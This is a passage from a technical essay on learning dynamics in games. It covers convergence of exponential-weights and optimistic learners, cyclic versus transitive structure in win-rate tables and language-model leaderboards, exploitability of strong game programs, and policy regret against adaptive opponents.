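The two learners in the table fail to converge, but they still earn exactly 0 per round on average throughout, which is the value of rock-paper-scissors. Circling also doesn't make a learner easy to exploit, provided that it keeps learning. If an opponent plays only paper from round 19 onwards, the learner's expected loss is 0.62 points in that round and 0.13 in the next. By the third round, its weights have moved far enough towards scissors to give it an expected gain of 0.44. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that, in continuous time, a learner's average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever the opponent does. For exponential weights with three actions, the constant is ln 3, or about 1.1. This guarantee holds while the learner circles, but no longer applies if its developers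 freeze it at one point on the loop.

### Making current play converge

An ordinary learner is always slightly late, because it responds to the mix its opponent has just used. Optimistic learning corrects for the delay by assuming that the latest change in payoffs will continue. An ordinary learner raises 2 to the power of an action's latest payoff, while an optimistic learner uses twice that payoff minus the previous one as the exponent. If paper earned 0.25 in one round and 0.29 in the next, its exponent is 0.33.

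Under the optimistic rule, two learners that start with the same mix as before and make an ordinary first update spiral inwards. Exploitability falls from 0.25 a round at the start to 0.19 in round 7, 0.08 in round 13 and 0.04 in round 19. Close to the equal mix, their distance from it shrinks by about 11% a round, whereas under the ordinary rule it grows by about 8%. But if the learners multiply weights by more than about 2.7 per point of payoff, instead of 2, they spiral outwards near the equal mix under the optimistic rule too.

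*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) showed that optimistic exponential weights converges in two-player zero-sum games. Earlier work had shown this for an optimistic form of gradient descent, but only when players' choices were unconstrained, which excludes probabilities. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) describes another variant that looks ahead. When the equilibrium is unique, this variant gets closer to it in every round until play is nearly there.

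Both optimistic methods bring average play to equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/T after T rounds, but current play can take longer to converge. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* connects the speed of this convergence to how quickly an algorithm discards old payoffs. Exponential weights keeps all past payoffs in its running totals, so a long run of success for one action can delay the response to a change.

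Another fix penalizes each player for moving away from a reference strategy. The learner subtracts τ·ln(x/r) from an action's payoff, where x is the action's current probability, r is its probability in the reference strategy and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This lowers the payoff of an action that has become much more common than in the reference. The penalty acts like friction and turns the loop into an inward spiral.

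The spiral ends at a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium, so once play has settled, the learner makes that compromise its new reference and starts again. In rock-paper-scissors with τ = 1/3, each stage roughly halves the distance to the equal mix once play is close, so ten stages reduce that distance about a thousandfold. A larger τ makes each stage settle faster but leaves play nearer the old reference. Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind proved in 2021 that a method of this kind converges in two-player zero-sum games. DeepNash, their program for the board game Stratego, uses it on a large scale.

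### Shapley's game, where averages fail too

Average play is reliable only in zero-sum games. In fictitious play, both players use follow the leader. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that their average play approaches equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that it can fail to do so in other games. Shapley's result is the standard counterexample, and *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) cites it among the classical evidence that natural learning rules can fail to find an equilibrium.

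Shapley's game is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors with 1 point for a win and nothing for a loss or a tie, which makes it general-sum. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each move with equal probability, which earns each an average of 1/3 point per round. The best response to the opponent's past move frequencies is now to play the move that beats their most common one, as FREQBOT2 does.

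Suppose the first player opens with rock, the second opens with paper, and each keeps its current move when two replies are equally good. The first player switches to scissors in round 2 and plays it 6 times. It then plays paper 19 times, rock 48 times and scissors 110 times. Every run is longer than all the earlier rounds combined, so the averages never settle. Paper makes up 73% of the first player's moves after round 26, rock 66% after round 74, and scissors 63% after round 184.

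The players nevertheless do better than at equilibrium. They never tie, so one of them wins a point in every round. After 184 rounds the first player has averaged 0.39 points and the second 0.61, both above the equilibrium average of 1/3. Outside zero-sum games, then, players can score more when they fail to reach equilibrium.

### Equilibria that form a loop

*No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) extended the negative result from zero-sum games to general ones. Under continuous-time follow-the-regularised-leader learning, an equilibrium can be stable and attracting only if it is strict, meaning that every player has exactly one best response. A player who randomises at equilibrium has more than one, so these learners never reliably settle on a mixed equilibrium, even when they start close to one.

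Perhaps a cleverer rule could reach equilibrium in every game. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics*, ruled this out for a demanding definition of convergence. They considered every rule that moves the players continuously and deterministically from their current mixes, including rules that use both players' payoffs. Their counterexample is a 3×3 game related to rock-paper-scissors, which their 2022 preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, sets out in full:

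| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria. We can visit all six by changing one player's move at a time, going from top-left to top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre, bottom-left and back to top-left. At each step, the player who changes is indifferent between the two moves, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six edges.

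Because the space of all pairs of mixed strategies has no hole, a continuous motion can't draw all of it onto the loop of equilibria without tearing it somewhere. A rubber disc can't be pressed onto its own rim for the same reason, if the rim stays in place. Some starting points must therefore fail to reach the equilibria under any rule that changes strategies continuously. The proof makes this precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology that compares the shape of an attracting set with the shape of the space around it.

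The game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. With payoffs running from 0 to 1, an approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than some small amount ε by switching. These pairs form a thick ring around the old loop, and the ring survives small changes to the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues conclude that there is a set of games with positive measure in which no rule of this kind converges to the set of approximate equilibria, so a randomly chosen game has a positive probability of being one of them. Their method works for ε up to about 0.09.

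The theorem depends heavily on its definition of convergence. A rule's destination must be the whole connected set of equilibria, and the rule must allow no cycles, even ones that depend on arbitrarily small errors. The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, and some of those reach approximate equilibria almost surely.

A similar loop can appear in zero-sum games when players choose continuous quantities, such as a neural network's parameters, rather than probabilities over a few actions. A player's payoff may then have several peaks, and researchers often settle for local equilibria, where no player can gain by making a very small change. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoff is a quadratic function of all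 six. The game's local equilibria are a six-edged loop and one isolated point. No continuous, deterministic method that stays still at every local equilibrium can both keep this whole set stable and converge to it from every starting point. The result covers optimistic methods, so their success in rock-paper-scissors doesn't automatically carry over to training neural networks. It doesn't apply to methods that head for one selected local equilibrium.

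### Convergent rules that are too hard to compute

Nondegenerate games, which are almost all games, do have convergent rules. The simplest is to find an equilibrium and move straight towards it. This is unsatisfying as a theory of learning because the players must solve the game before their first step. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) ask whether any convergent rule avoids this problem. They require only that the players can compute each step in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the game, even if reaching equilibrium takes exponentially many steps.

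They show that three families of rules can't meet this requirement for all the games they are meant to cover unless certain classes of computational problems that most researchers believe are different turn out to be the same.

If a learning rule moved straight toward an equilibrium in every game, a single step would reveal a line that passes through one. The paper gives an efficient method for finding an equilibrium on a known line, so if such a rule were efficient, we could find equilibria efficiently in every game. That would make P, the class of problems with efficient algorithms, equal to PPAD, the class of problems no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium.

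A learning rule can divide the space of strategies into regions, draw play towards a different equilibrium in each, and blend the directions near the borders. From a random point, the rule's step almost never points exactly at an equilibrium unless the game has only one. A fast way to compute the steps would therefore give a fast randomised test for whether a game has a unique equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, so NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, would equal RP, a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve.

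Other learning rules might have a Lyapunov function, a score that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If the players could compute both the rule and its score efficiently, finding an equilibrium would become a form of local search, and the complexity class PPAD would equal its subclass CLS.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that P = PPAD if any efficiently computable rule converges in every game. They also explain why this may be hard to prove. The three results above rely on querying the rule as a black box for its output at chosen points. An adversary can defeat that approach by answering every query with a tiny step of a well-known rule that doesn't converge in general. The questioner could have computed these answers alone, and the adversary can still construct a convergent rule consistent with them afterwards.

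The conjecture appears to be open as of early December 2026. Soleymani and colleagues discussed the work in November without mentioning a resolution. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model, lists a theorem about PPAD but nothing about convergent learning rules. The three results on particular families also remain conditional, because if P equalled NP, all these classes would coincide and the results would rule out nothing. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described the P versus NP question as unsolved on 3 December.

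## How much real games resemble rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has no best move, but most games that people study for years seem to have better and worse players. A chess master beats a beginner whatever their styles. Ratings and self-play both rely on skill deciding most results, so it matters how much of a real game is cyclic in the way rock-paper-scissors is.

### Splitting a table of results

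Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, which ratings describe completely, and a cyclic part, which they can't describe at all. The calculation needs only averages. Let φ(v, w) be agent v's margin against agent w, for instance its win rate minus 50%. The rating f(v) is v's average margin over all the agents, counting a tie with itself. Then

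φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

where c is whatever the ratings leave over. These leftover margins average zero for each agent, so extra wins against some opponents come with extra losses to others.

Suppose program A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70%, and C beats A in 55%. Their average margins, and so their ratings, are +5, 0 and −5 percentage points.

| Match | Win rate | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part | Elo's prediction |
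|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70% | +20 | +5 | +15 | 55% |
| B against C | 70% | +20 | +5 | +15 | 55% |
| A against C | 45% | −5 | +10 | −15 | 60% |

Elo ratings fitted to the same results put A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C. Predictions from these ratings are wrong by 15 percentage points in every match, and they favour A over C when C is the actual favourite. Playing more games would make the rating estimates more precise but would not correct these errors.

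The ratings also depend on who else takes part. If someone enters a second copy of C, A's average margin falls to 2.5 and B's rises to 5, so B overtakes A although no program has changed. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a rating method that copies can't influence. One of its examples is a lopsided version of Shapley's game with the equilibrium mixture entered as a fourth strategy. Ranking by average result puts that mixture third of four, although it is the only one that no opponent can exploit. The new method rates all four equally.

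A rating can fail to rank the best player first even when there is no cycle. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example in which A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C 88% of the time. B gets the highest rating because it has a higher average win rate than A.

A cyclic part in the win rates doesn't prove that a cycle exists. Suppose three players are 400 Elo points apart and their results follow Elo exactly. The stronger player then wins 91% of games between neighbours and 99% between the top and bottom players. Splitting these win rates into transitive and cyclic parts gives a cyclic part of about 11 percentage points, because win rates can't exceed 100%. The cyclic part disappears if the win rates are first converted to log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses), a scale that Balduzzi and colleagues also allow. Studies that measure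 cyclicity on different scales are therefore not always comparable. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proposes a measure that exceeds 1 when the cyclic part is large, and finds that estimating it takes more data in more intransitive games.

### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use a purely cyclic game to show how self-play can fail. Each agent is a point (v₁, v₂) in a disc, and its margin against another agent is

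φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

For two agents on the rim of a disc of radius 1, this is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from v to w. An agent therefore beats every agent less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to every agent less than half a turn clockwise from it.

A new version has to move clockwise to beat its predecessor. If each version moves 30° along the rim, it beats the last one by 0.5. But the sixth new version ties with the original, the seventh loses to it by 0.5, and the ninth loses by 1, the worst possible result. The twelfth is the same as the original, although a developer who tested each version only against the last would have recorded twelve improvements in a row.

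Every agent in the disc has an average margin of zero, so ratings can't distinguish between them. The agent at the centre ties with everyone, so it is an equilibrium strategy, but it can't exploit any opponent's weaknesses. Agents near the rim win and lose by larger margins.

Balduzzi and colleagues therefore train a population instead of a single agent. The first method trains each new agent against the equilibrium mixture of the existing population. In the disc game, this stops working as soon as the population includes a rock-paper-scissors trio around the centre, because no agent can beat the trio's equilibrium mixture. The second method trains each agent in the mixture only against those it already beats or ties with, which pushes the population outwards. They compared the methods on Colonel Blotto, where two players divide a budget of coins among several areas and the higher bidder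 wins each area. The second method produced the strongest population, and the final agent from ordinary self-play did worst.

### The spinning-top hypothesis

Theorists often study Blotto and the disc game, but few people play them for fun. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people do enjoy share a different structure, which resembles a spinning top. The top's height represents skill, and its width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level, which is greatest in the middle and small at both ends.

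"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" starts its argument from what keeps people playing. Players who practise need to see themselves start beating the less experienced, which requires a strong transitive part, meaning that better players reliably beat worse ones. A game is also more interesting if it has many styles with different strengths, so that players of similar skill can have lopsided records against each other. The paper argues that these differences fade near the top, where results depend mostly on skill. At the bottom are strategies that try to lose, and few strategies lose to everyone.

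They also proved that the wide part can be enormous. Their theorem applies to games in which each player can send the other n bits of information through moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. For any table of wins, draws and losses among 2ⁿ strategies, such a game contains deterministic strategies that produce exactly that table. In the proof, each strategy has an identity number, which the player encodes in the opening moves. Both players then look up their two numbers in the table and play out the result listed there.

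In tic-tac-toe, each player can communicate 5.58 bits through its moves before the result is settled, which is enough to reproduce any table of wins and losses among 47 strategies. In Go, each player can encode at least 1,000 bits in the order in which it places stones on its own half of the board, and one of them can then resign. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. A ten-minute game of StarCraft allows at least 36,000 bits. Rock-paper-scissors allows none, since the first move settles the result.

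These strategies are absurd ways to play, because players who use them cooperate to produce a prescribed result. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the middle of the spinning top, since the players are trying neither to win nor to lose. The theorem proves that long cycles exist but not where they are, so the claim about the top's shape needs other evidence.

### Nash clusters and the size of a training population

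Czarnecki and colleagues measure the shape by sorting strategies into Nash clusters. They find an equilibrium of the whole table, put every strategy it uses into the first cluster, remove those strategies and repeat the process with the rest. If there are several equilibria, they choose the one that spreads its probability most evenly. They use a cluster's position in the order as a measure of skill and its size as a measure of cycling.

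In the earlier example, the equilibrium plays A and C with probability 4/9 each and B with probability 1/9. Suppose a new program, D, beats C 60% of the time but loses 90% of its games to A and to B. D's margin against the equilibrium mixture is about −18 points, so it goes into a second cluster by itself. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that an earlier cluster always has a mixture that at least breaks even against anything in a later one. A single program in the earlier cluster can still lose to one in a later cluster, as C does to D.

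Training against one opponent is therefore risky. A developer who trained only against C could end up with D, which beats C but is worse overall. A second theorem gives a remedy. If the training population includes every member of a cluster, any new strategy that beats the whole population must belong to a better cluster, because the cluster's equilibrium mixture would at least break even against any strategy from the same cluster or a later one.

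Czarnecki and colleagues work out how large the training population must be in a simplified game with distinct layers, where every strategy in one layer beats every strategy in the layers below. Training replaces one member of the population at a time with a strategy that beats all the current members. A population that starts below the widest layer must be at least as large as that layer to be sure of progress. If the population has a member above the widest layer, it needs to be only as large as the lowest layer it occupies. Programs that start from human games or use a strong search begin higher up, so they should need fewer opponents. The researchers suggest that this is why fairly simple self-play was enough for Go, while AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used a league of varied opponents.

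The theorems assume a finite, symmetric, two-player zero-sum game with deterministic strategies. They also assume that training finds a strategy that beats every member of the population, whereas practical methods usually aim to win on average. Finding the size of the widest layer would require searching the whole game tree, which would already solve the game. The results are therefore more useful for explaining why populations help than for deciding how many agents to train.

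### Tests on nine games

Czarnecki and colleagues looked for the shape in nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it where making a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, 3×3 and 4×4 Go, 3×3 and 4×4 Quoridor, and StarCraft II. Tic-tac-toe alone has about 10⁵⁶⁷ deterministic strategies that differ in behaviour, so they had to sample. For each of the eight board games, they built 2,000 agents from standard search methods, varying how far ahead each agent looked and its random seed. Some were designed to lose. Removing duplicates left about 1,000 agents per game.

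All nine games had their largest Nash clusters at middling skill, but some of the games included for contrast did not. In Blotto, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, because stronger players have to randomise over more ways of dividing the same coins. Kuhn poker looked similar. Security problems and other contests with hidden choices may resemble Blotto more than Go.

The paper then simulated training inside each sampled game. Each simulation started with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Training with small populations went in cycles, but above a critical population size, which varied by game, it reached the strongest agents in almost every case. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game that followed Elo exactly.

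There are two reasons to be cautious about the shape. First, the StarCraft data came from 900 agents in AlphaStar's league, each trained to beat earlier ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the data reflect AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself. Second, the earliest agents lose to nearly all the others and so look as if they were trying to lose, which produces the narrow bottom.

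The other reason comes from a random model in the paper's appendix. Each strategy gets a skill drawn from a bell curve, and each pair of strategies gets a random match-up effect whose typical size is the same at every skill level. This model also produces a spinning top, because most strategies have middling skill and so have many near-equals to form cycles with. The paper presents it as a simple model of real games, but it also shows that a narrow top can appear just because a sample contains few strong agents, even if match-up effects are just as large among them.

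### Human games of Xiangqi

In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) looked for the same shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) played online. They grouped players by Elo rating and built a table of average results between groups. The Nash clusters were largest at middle ratings, and three-way cycles were most common among groups that won between 40% and 60% of the time.

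This is useful evidence from people instead of search programs, but the method favours the expected result. Where two groups had never met, Li and colleagues used Elo's prediction, which can't produce a cycle. Where groups had met only a few times, chance could produce a cycle between groups with similar ratings. Averaging over players with similar ratings also hides how individual styles fare against each other.

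They also reported a cycle among three successive versions of a self-play program. The first version beat the second 62% of the time, and the second beat the third 54% of the time. For the remaining match-up, the paper gives a win rate of 63% but misprints the pairing. Each pair played at least 100 games. In only 100 games, two evenly matched versions could easily produce a 54% result by chance, so this example suggests a cycle but doesn't establish one.

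### Comparisons of language models

Language models provide much larger tables. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into one score per language model using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same formula as Elo.

Xing tested whether one score per model is enough, using 15,001 decisive votes among 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). The votes also combine different people and prompts, which can create a cyclic part even if each person's preferences are consistent.

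*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models and found that the scores fail for close relatives, whose results against each other are more lopsided than predicted. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, although their results against other models implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so the few remaining differences decide the vote. The results count against Xing's suggestion that limited attention causes the departures from a single score, because limited attention would make models that are hard to tell apart look more evenly matched.

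Correcting for family relationships barely changed the leaderboard, and no model moved more than three places. Methods that allow for cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary scores did. The errors were mostly in how often the better model won rather than in which model was better. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in an older set of Arena votes, where GPT-4 beat every other selected model but the full set of models did not form a consistent order.

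Cycles are more common in single judgements. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) had language models choose between other models' answers. In four trios of models, GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave cyclic verdicts on 21% to 23%, and its choices depended heavily on which answer came first. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both answer orders left no cycles among 20 models. The ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent, and only 20% of models kept the same place regardless of the opponent used.

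Developers also use such comparisons to train language models. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies Balduzzi and colleagues' split to this problem, with a Bradley–Terry score for the transitive part and a separate model for the cyclic part.

Ranking language models by popular vote looks much more like chess than rock-paper-scissors. But neither model in these comparisons sees the other's answer or tries to make the other model fail, so the results are little evidence of what happens when one model attacks or bargains with another.

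### Do strong agents escape cycles?

Even in a game shaped like a spinning top, a strong agent may still need to worry about counter-strategies. A perfect player is an exception in a game like chess or Go, where nothing is hidden. It has a deterministic strategy that secures the value of the game against everyone, so no cycle can include that strategy. Czarnecki and colleagues also present a calculation for tic-tac-toe that covers all strategies of a given search depth instead of a sample. The cycle length that their theorem guarantees falls rapidly as the search gets deeper, but it is only a lower bound, so longer cycles could remain.

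The evidence is much weaker for agents that are strong but imperfect, because the samples contain players built to do well in general. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may be part of a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, a table that leaves out scissors makes rock look useless and paper look unbeatable.

Beating a large sample of opponents doesn't show that a program will beat one that adapts. If a program beats 1,000 opponents drawn at random from some population, it probably loses to fewer than 0.3% of that population. That estimate helps if the next opponent comes from the same population. But an adaptive opponent searches for strategies that beat the program, and may find one that the population didn't contain.

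The construction with identity numbers shows how extreme the exception can be. Suppose an excellent Go program had an added rule that it resigns if its opponent opens with a particular sequence of ten moves. Its rating would hardly change, since almost nobody plays that sequence by accident. But a beginner who knew the sequence would beat the program every time, the program would easily beat ordinary players, and those players would beat the beginner, so one of the strongest players would be part of a cycle. No developer would add such a rule on purpose, but training can leave weaknesses with a similar effect, and researchers have found weak Go programs that reliably beat superhuman ones.

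Czarnecki and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that training algorithms may find very weak strategies that happen to beat a particular opponent. They conclude that cycles may affect algorithms more than human players. Their hypothesis concerns how common cycles are at each level of skill, but a single counter-strategy is enough to defeat a deployed system, even if such strategies are rare.

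A better test is to train an opponent against each strong agent and measure how often it wins. Li and colleagues did this for two Xiangqi programs. An attacker won 25.53% of its games against a program trained by ordinary self-play in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. The attacker won 8.41% against JiangJun, which trained against the equilibrium mixture of a population and had won over 99% of its games against people. The comparison suggests that population training made the program harder to exploit, but both figures probably understate how exploitable the programs are. A best response would do at least as well as a copy of the program, which would break even, so unless most of the remaining games were draws, the attacker was well short of a best response.

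## Opponents that remember the learner's past play

When an opponent has a long memory, one early move can affect the rest of a match. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show this with a game between partners in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. The learner has two actions, and its partner can play either of them or a third, safe action. The table gives the learner's payoff.

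| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays A** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays B** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A grim-trigger partner plays A as long as the learner matches it, but after a single mismatch it plays safe forever. Another partner might do the same with B, and the learner can't tell before the first round which one it has.

In a 1,000-round match, a learner that guesses right can earn 2,000 points. If it guesses wrong, it gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the other 999, whatever it does, so it loses about a point a round. If it picks its first move by tossing a coin, its expected loss is about half a point a round. No other rule does better against both partners, because every rule picks one of the two first moves with a probability of at most one half.

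External regret barely reflects this loss. After a wrong guess, the partner played A once and safe 999 times. Against those moves, playing A every round would have scored 1,001 points, only 2 more than the learner's 999. The learner's external regret is therefore 0.002 a round, although it earned less than half of what it could have.

A more forgiving partner can be just as hard to learn to work with. Loftin and Oliehoek also study "open-ended" partners, which always leave a way back to cooperation. One of them expects the learner to play A for n rounds and then switch to B. It plays safe for n + 1 rounds and then starts playing A, but only if the learner hasn't switched. Until then, the learner gets 1 point whichever action it chooses, so it has no evidence that continuing to play A will soon score higher. A learner that ever gives up on A will do so too early for some value of n, and one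 that never gives up on A will fail against the same partner with A and B swapped.

### Counting the opponent's reactions

Policy regret puts the opponent's reactions into the comparison. Write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the payoff in round t to a learner that has played a₁, …, aₜ, so that a payoff can depend on the whole history. The two kinds of regret over T rounds are then

external regret = max over y of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

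policy regret = max over y of Σ uₜ(y, …, y) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

In the partner game, the learner that guessed wrong has an external regret of 2 points and a policy regret of 1,001.

Arora and colleagues, who defined policy regret in this form in 2012, point out that the first formula makes sense only if the learner could play y without the opponent noticing. A learner can even keep external regret low by playing badly. Suppose an opponent responds to a certain action by making every action worthless in the next round. A learner that always plays this action earns almost nothing, but its external regret stops growing because every alternative in the comparison earns almost nothing too.

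An opponent can cause high policy regret without punishing the learner indefinitely for a past action. EXP3 is a version of exponential weights for learners that see only the payoff of the action they played. Arora and colleagues describe an opponent that runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and assigns each action a loss equal to EXP3's current probability of playing it. EXP3 drifts towards playing every action equally often, so with two actions it loses half a point a round. A player who stuck to one action would lose very little, because the copied calculation would soon give that action a probability close to zero.

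Learning becomes possible if the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last m moves. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each action for a block of rounds, then updates once using the block's average payoff. Only the first m rounds of a block are affected by what the learner did before it. In the remaining rounds, the opponent behaves as though the learner had always played this action, which is the situation policy regret uses for comparison. Longer blocks reduce the share of affected rounds but leave fewer updates. With blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds, total policy regret is of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the blocks are about 100 rounds long and policy regret is of order 10,000 points, whereas external regret can be of order 1,000. Ofer Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that a learner that sees only its own payoffs can't improve on the T^(2/3) rate.

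A learner can have low policy regret and still play badly. The rock-paper-scissors program COPYBOT beats every constant action from the second round on, so a learner that lost to it in every round would have almost no policy regret, even though a simple rotation of moves beats COPYBOT. A stricter measure must also compare the learner with strategies that respond to the situation.

### Games with changing states

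Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend policy regret to Markov games, in which the players' moves also change the state of play. An episode lasts H steps, and in each of S states the learner chooses among A actions. A policy specifies what to do in every state at every step. Policy regret is the learner's shortfall over T episodes from the best fixed policy. The opponent knows the learner's policy for each episode before responding, so the learner is like the player who commits first in a Stackelberg game.

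The table shows how well the learner can do against different opponents. The first three rows give lower bounds for the worst opponent of each type, and the last row gives what an algorithm achieves.

| Opponent | Policy regret over T episodes |
|---|---|
| Remembers every past policy | Proportional to T |
| Ignores the learner but switches among L policies | At least of order √(T × (SA/L)^L) |
| Has a fixed rule for replying to the current policy | At least of order T, until T reaches the number of policies |
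| Has a fixed rule and replies similarly to similar policies | At most of order √T, apart from logarithms |

The proof for unlimited memory resembles the grim-trigger example. Let p be the probability of the policy that the learner is most likely to use in the first episode. The opponent reacts only to this episode. If the learner uses that policy, the opponent plays a damaging strategy in every later episode, and otherwise it plays a generous one. With probability p, the learner then loses a constant amount in every episode. Its external regret is zero because no later change of policy would help. It could have done better only by choosing a different policy in the first episode.

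Picking the opening policy at random from a large set to make p tiny doesn't help the learner against an opponent who rewards only the learner's least likely opening policy and punishes all the others. With N policies, the learner fails with probability at least 1 − 1/N, which is one half in Loftin and Oliehoek's game and close to 1 in a game with many policies.

An opponent that never reacts to the learner can also be hard to learn against if it keeps changing its policy. In the second result, the opponent switches among L policies in an order fixed in advance, and the learner can't tell which one it is facing. In one such game, with ten opponent policies, 50 states and four actions for the learner, the lower bound on total regret over T episodes is of order √(T × 4¹⁰). Ignoring constants, the learner needs at least about 100 million episodes to bring average regret down to 0.1 per episode.

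The third opponent plays generously only if the learner uses one secret policy, and every other policy earns the learner nothing. A failed attempt gives no clue to the secret policy, so the learner has to try policies one by one. With A actions, S states and H steps, there are A^(HS) deterministic policies, because each policy picks an action for every combination of step and state. Two actions, three states and four steps give 2¹² = 4,096 policies. Two actions, ten states and ten steps give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and trying them all at a billion episodes a second would take about 40 trillion years. Showing the learner the opponent's policy after every episode doesn't help, because the learner still doesn't find out how the opponent would reply to untried policies.

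### Similar strategies and similar replies

The lock works because the opponent can give unrelated replies to two almost identical policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent consistent if its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's policies do in that state and step. The learner can then study the replies for each state and step separately. In the example with 2¹⁰⁰ policies, it has only HSA = 200 replies to learn.

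Their algorithm has policy regret of order √T against consistent opponents that react only to the current policy. If the opponent also has two actions in the ten-state example, the main terms of the bound fall below a tenth of the maximum reward per episode after about nine million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, which is feasible but a lot of practice for such a small game.

If the opponent remembers the last m policies, the learner should change policy rarely, because after each change the opponent needs m − 1 episodes to settle into its reply. A second algorithm does this and also achieves √T regret if the learner knows an upper limit on m. Both algorithms keep the number of episodes low, but they search the whole set of policies for the most promising one, which takes an impractical amount of computation when there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

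Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent has good reason to be consistent, since arbitrary replies gain it nothing. But an opponent that plans ahead can easily violate this condition. For example, suppose a burglar decides at step 1 whether to enter a building and would reach the safe at step 2. If the guard starts watching the safe at step 2, a sensible burglar stays out at step 1. This change violates consistency, because the guard's behaviour at step 1 is the same as before. The condition is therefore better suited to opponents that react to the learner's current behaviour than to those that anticipate its later behaviour.

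Planning opponents are not always hard to learn against. If the opponent in a zero-sum game always chooses the most damaging reply to the learner's current policy, policy regret equals the learner's shortfall from the value of the game. A known algorithm keeps that shortfall to order √T.

### Tit-for-tat and fading memory

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) compares the learner with strategies that can react to the history of play. Its example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

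Two tit-for-tat players earn 600 points each over 1,000 rounds. Constant defection would have scored 1,000 points against the same 1,000 cooperative moves, so each player's external regret is 400. But the opponent would have retaliated, and a player who defected throughout would have scored only 200.8 points, 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later one. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which scores 600.4. Each player's repeated policy regret, the measure that Liu and colleagues propose, is therefore only 0.4 points. Two learners that keep external regret low must end up defecting in almost every round, earning 0.2 points a round each.

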